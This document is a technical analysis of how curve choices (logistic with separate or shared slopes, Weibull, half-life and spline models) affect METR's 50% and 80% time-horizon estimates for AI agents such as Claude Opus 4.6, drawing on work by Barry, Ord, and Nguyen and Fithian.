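For several of the curves, Barry lists Opus 4.6's horizons after adjusting for errors in human times, and the percentage by which the adjustment changed them. Undoing those changes gives the unadjusted horizons to within a few minutes.

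| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's logistic, separate slopes | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 17 min | 9 |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 10 |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 5 |

The shared slope lowers the 50% horizon by almost a third. Judging by the last column, this slope is about 0.84, compared with 0.6 for the curve that METR fits to Opus 4.6 alone. The ceiling has much less effect, probably because METR's ordinary curve for Opus 4.6 already predicts failure on about 2% of one-minute tasks, four times the minimum failure rate that the ceiling sets.

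The Weibull curve and local regression both leave the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 almost unchanged, with local regression putting it at about 1 hour 7 minutes. The local regression result slightly supports METR's estimate, because results on very long tasks don't pull down the local regression curve at one hour.

For recent agents, Barry found that alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35 percent and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100 percent. These changes mostly stay within METR's intervals. For Opus 4.6, METR's interval for the 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the choice of tasks affects the estimate far more than the choice of curve does.

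### Predicting tasks outside the fit

A flexible curve can match the results used to fit it and still predict new tasks badly. Barry therefore tested how well each curve predicts results left out of the fit. For every pair of an agent and a task family, he removed that agent's attempts on the family, fitted the curve again and predicted the agent's success rate on each of the missing tasks. He scored the predictions against the actual results with both squared error and log-loss. He removed whole families because including an agent's results on a 3x3 crossword would make its success rate on a 5x5 one unfairly easy to predict.

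The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best on both measures. Local regression, the Weibull curve and the logistic curves with separate slopes, with or without the ceiling, came close behind with similar results. Barry doesn't include the Cauchy curve or the other three flexible methods in this second group.

The test provides only weak evidence about which horizon estimate is right for the strongest agents. METR's old logistic fit, with the mistaken penalty, predicted about as well as the corrected one, even though the correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 to 12 hours. The test averages over many agents, and it can't show how accurate predictions are for tasks longer than any in the suite.

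The success of the shared slope doesn't mean that all agents have the same slope. It means that METR's data are too noisy to measure the differences well. To see how noisy, take the imaginary suite with seven unrelated tasks per doubling, where an agent always or never passes a given task. If $\rho$ is the number of tasks per natural-log unit and the suite extends well beyond the horizon in both directions, then

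$$\text{standard error of } \beta \approx \sqrt{\frac{3\beta^3}{\pi^2\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 10.1$ and a true slope of 0.87, the standard error is 0.14. The fitted slope would fall between about 0.6 and 1.15 in 95 percent of redrawn suites, and the 50% horizon could be anywhere from 3.4 to 10 times the 80% horizon. The slopes in Hilton's list of early agents range from 0.71 to 1.13, so they could all be estimates of the same number. If the agents' true slopes differ by less than the standard errors of the fitted slopes, the average slope is usually a better estimate of an agent's true slope than its own fitted slope.

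Even Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6 is at the edge of this range. The range should be wider for Opus 4.6 than for an average agent, since the suite has few tasks longer than Opus 4.6's horizon. Opus 4.5 has a similar slope, but this adds little evidence because both agents attempted the same tasks.

A shared slope also prevents some odd results. An agent's 50% horizon then depends only on its weighted share of passes, so an extra pass always lengthens it. Two agents' curves also can't cross. But the 80% horizon adds no information about an agent, because it is always about a fifth of the 50% horizon, even for an agent that is unusually unreliable on short tasks.

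Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 agents and found that the shared slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 scores. The exception was the score for the accuracy of the 50% horizon with all tasks weighted equally. The case for the shared slope is therefore stronger for the curve as a whole than for the 50% horizon, which is METR's headline number.

### A constant failure rate

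An even simpler curve has one parameter for each agent and no slope at all. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length $h$ and a 25% chance of completing one of length $2h$. Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, suggested that this happens because a long task is a series of steps, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

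Under the half-life curve, the 50% horizon is always $\log 0.5/\log 0.8$, or 3.1, times the 80% horizon. This was close to the ratio in METR's data at the time, which was 3.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes to 15). Ord drew half-life curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, with one fewer parameter. He left a formal test to later work.

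The curve did not suit the human participants, who passed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20 percent of the 12-hour ones. A constant failure rate would leave only 0.4 percent after 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. (Ord's paper gives 6.25 percent, the value after four half-lives.)

Recent agents don't fit it well either. For Opus 4.6, a half-life of 12 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, more than three times METR's value. The Weibull curve can match both horizons, because its ratio is $3.1^{1/k}$. Solving for the shape gives

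$$k = \frac{\log 3.1}{\log 10.3} \approx 0.49$$

Barry's own Weibull fit for Opus 4.6 has nearly the same ratio, so its shape parameter is also about 0.5. The table compares the predictions of three curves that each have a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Human time | Half-life curve | Weibull, shape 0.5 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| 15 minutes | 98.6% | 90% | 91% |
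| 2 hours | 89% | 75% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 18% | 33% | 37% |

With a shape of 0.5, the success rate is squared when a task is four times as long, instead of twice as long. If every task worked this way, an agent's failure rate per minute would fall as it progressed, and after four hours it would be half the rate after one hour.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after another researcher fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for the human participants. Ord concluded that failure rates fall during a task, more so for people than for agents.

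A Weibull shape below 1 doesn't by itself show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but the half-life is 20 minutes on a third of the tasks, 4 hours on another third and 48 hours on the rest. Over all the tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is 3 hours 28 minutes and its 80% horizon is 22 minutes. The ratio of 9.5 corresponds to a Weibull shape of 0.5, although the failure rate never falls during any task. The tasks with a short half-life cause most of the early failures, and the longer successes come mainly from the others.

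Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that a mix of tasks with constant failure rates can produce any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less and any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing evidence. If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, its chance of passing two attempts out of two equals its chance of passing one attempt at a task twice as long with the same failure rate. This also holds for averages over many tasks, provided the mix of failure rates is the same at every length. The curve for passing both attempts is then METR's usual curve shifted one doubling toward shorter tasks. Failure rates that fall during a task would produce a larger shift, and rising rates a smaller one.

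In METR's data, the shift was not significantly more than one doubling for any agent in any of the paper's main analyses. For the five strongest agents on the original suite, it was significantly less, which suggests rising failure rates. On TH1.1, however, this result disappears when the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times. It also depends on assumptions that METR's data can't test, such as that a long task behaves like a longer version of a short one. The data therefore give no good reason to think that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but they don't firmly establish the opposite.

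The half-life curve fits better on a more uniform set of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from a website for computational mathematics. Holmes and Schmitt used the five fastest human solvers to set each problem's human time. They sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted half-life curves to 22 AI systems. The median R² was 0.92. They left out groups in which a system solved nothing, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it is.

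They also fitted METR's logistic curve to these results. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.4 hours, roughly three times its 80% horizon, compared with ten times on METR's suite. Only three or four of the problems were longer than the 50% horizons of the strongest systems, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, such a large difference for the same model suggests that the tasks in METR's suite are at least partly responsible for the shallow curve there.

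The choice between the Weibull and logistic curves matters most at very high success rates. Ord finds that the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is one-twentieth of the logistic value. The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better overall. The two curves in the table nearly agree at 80% and differ only about twofold at 99%, so most of the twentyfold difference Ord finds must come from fits that already disagree at lower success rates.

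### A shared curve that can bend

Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope and relaxed the straight line. Their simpler model, Model 1, is

$$\text{log-odds} = \alpha_{\text{agent}} - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the agent's ability and $f$ is a monotone spline that converts human time into difficulty. If $f$ is a straight line, this is the logistic curve with a shared slope, which they used as the baseline.

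All 26 agents share the same $f$. In Barry's version, each agent had its own spline, and Nguyen and Fithian think this is why it predicted less well. A bend that appears in many agents' results is easier to distinguish from noise than one that appears in a single agent's. Nguyen and Fithian's spline is also simpler, with 4 interior knots compared with 15 in Barry's.

Model 2 is an item-response model, so it also estimates a difficulty for each task:

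$$\theta_{\text{task}} = f(\log_2 t) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect}$$

The family effect makes all the tasks in a family harder or easier together, and the task effect makes a single task harder or easier. Nguyen and Fithian calculate an agent's success rate at a given task length by averaging over the spread in difficulty.

They tested both models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting the models to four and predicting the fifth. Each of the 12 scores combines one of four measures of error with one of three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the measures are log-loss and squared error, as in Barry's test. The other two directly test the 50% and 80% horizons.

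For the 80% horizon, each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points, and each pass on a longer task adds 0.2. Suppose an agent passes 80 percent of the tasks at a certain length. If the horizon is just above that length, the average penalty on those tasks is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. If the horizon is just below it, the average penalty is the same, $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. At lengths where the agent passes more than 80 percent, the penalty is smaller if the horizon is above that length, and where it passes less than 80 percent, the penalty is smaller if the horizon is below. The horizon with the best score is therefore the length at which the agent actually passes 80 percent of tasks.

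Both models beat the baseline on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. For the strongest agents, the new curves are nearly the same as the baseline, so they do little to help determine the horizon of an agent like Opus 4.6.

### The plateau from 2 to 30 minutes

The improvement comes from a bend in $f$. Difficulty for an agent rises roughly in a straight line over most of the suite but hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

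Suppose an agent's log-odds of success fall by 0.1 per doubling of task length between 2 and 30 minutes, and by 0.6 per doubling elsewhere. If its 50% horizon is 5 minutes, a small improvement that raises its log-odds by 0.5 on every task would increase its success rate on 5-minute tasks from 50% to 62%. Its horizon would rise eightfold, to 40 minutes. The same improvement would raise a one-hour horizon to only 1 hour 47 minutes.

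METR's straight line can't follow the plateau, so it predicts too steep a fall in success there. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for agents with horizons in this range lie outside METR's 95% intervals. But any horizon in this range is hard to estimate because the curve is nearly flat.

The plateau may partly reflect which tasks METR chose to write. Thomas Kwa says in the January note for METR that the organization mostly makes tasks that AI systems can't do yet but may be able to in one or two years. A five-minute task would then be more likely to enter the suite if it was unusually hard for its length. If so, the plateau could disappear in a suite with short tasks chosen differently.

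Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities $\alpha$ from Model 2. After they rescaled the abilities to fit METR's logarithmic scale, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's horizons matched these abilities more closely than they matched Model 2's horizons.

An R² this high is less surprising when the horizons differ by factors of hundreds. If the agents' log horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, an R² of 0.996 leaves a typical error of about 14 percent, which is still small compared with METR's intervals. METR's numbers therefore measure overall ability well, even where they don't accurately give the task length at which an agent passes half the time. They can do this because METR's fit uses an agent's results on all tasks, and the plateau covers only about 4 of the suite's 17 doublings.

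For most individual agents, the improvement over the baseline is too small to distinguish from zero, and the evidence for the new models comes mainly from pooling all the agents. The test also can't show what happens beyond 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply.

### METR's reasons for the logistic curve

Kwa agrees that a monotone spline would be better than the logistic curve for measuring horizons at success rates other than 50%. He gives four reasons METR hasn't switched. The 80% horizon began as an afterthought, METR wanted a method that was easy to understand, the suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters, and reproducing the analysis already takes about 300,000 logistic fits.

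The shortage of tasks is a good reason not to give each agent a more flexible curve, and Barry's test supports this. It is also a reason not to give each agent its own slope, as METR's method does. That method needs 52 parameters for 26 agents, while a shared slope needs 27. Nguyen and Fithian's Model 1 adds a bend with only a few more than 27, because they estimate the bend once for all the agents.

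A shared slope is also no harder to explain than separate ones. Its main drawback is that an agent's published horizon would change slightly whenever METR added another agent. METR could avoid this by estimating the slope once for each version of the suite and keeping it fixed. A spline is harder to explain. If the plateau comes from METR's choice of short tasks, the spline might also have to change with the suite.

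Computing time is the weakest reason. Most of the 300,000 fits are for the confidence intervals, which use 10,000 replicates for each agent. METR could use 1,000 and accept slightly less precise endpoints, or run the fits in parallel. Fitting all agents together would also make METR's bootstrap a paired one, which METR could use to compare agents directly.

The 80% horizon was an afterthought, which explains the original choice of curve, but METR now reports it alongside the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon depends heavily on each agent's slope, which the held-out tests suggest METR can't estimate well. Keeping the logistic curve is easier to defend for the 50% horizon, because other curves mostly give estimates within the published intervals.
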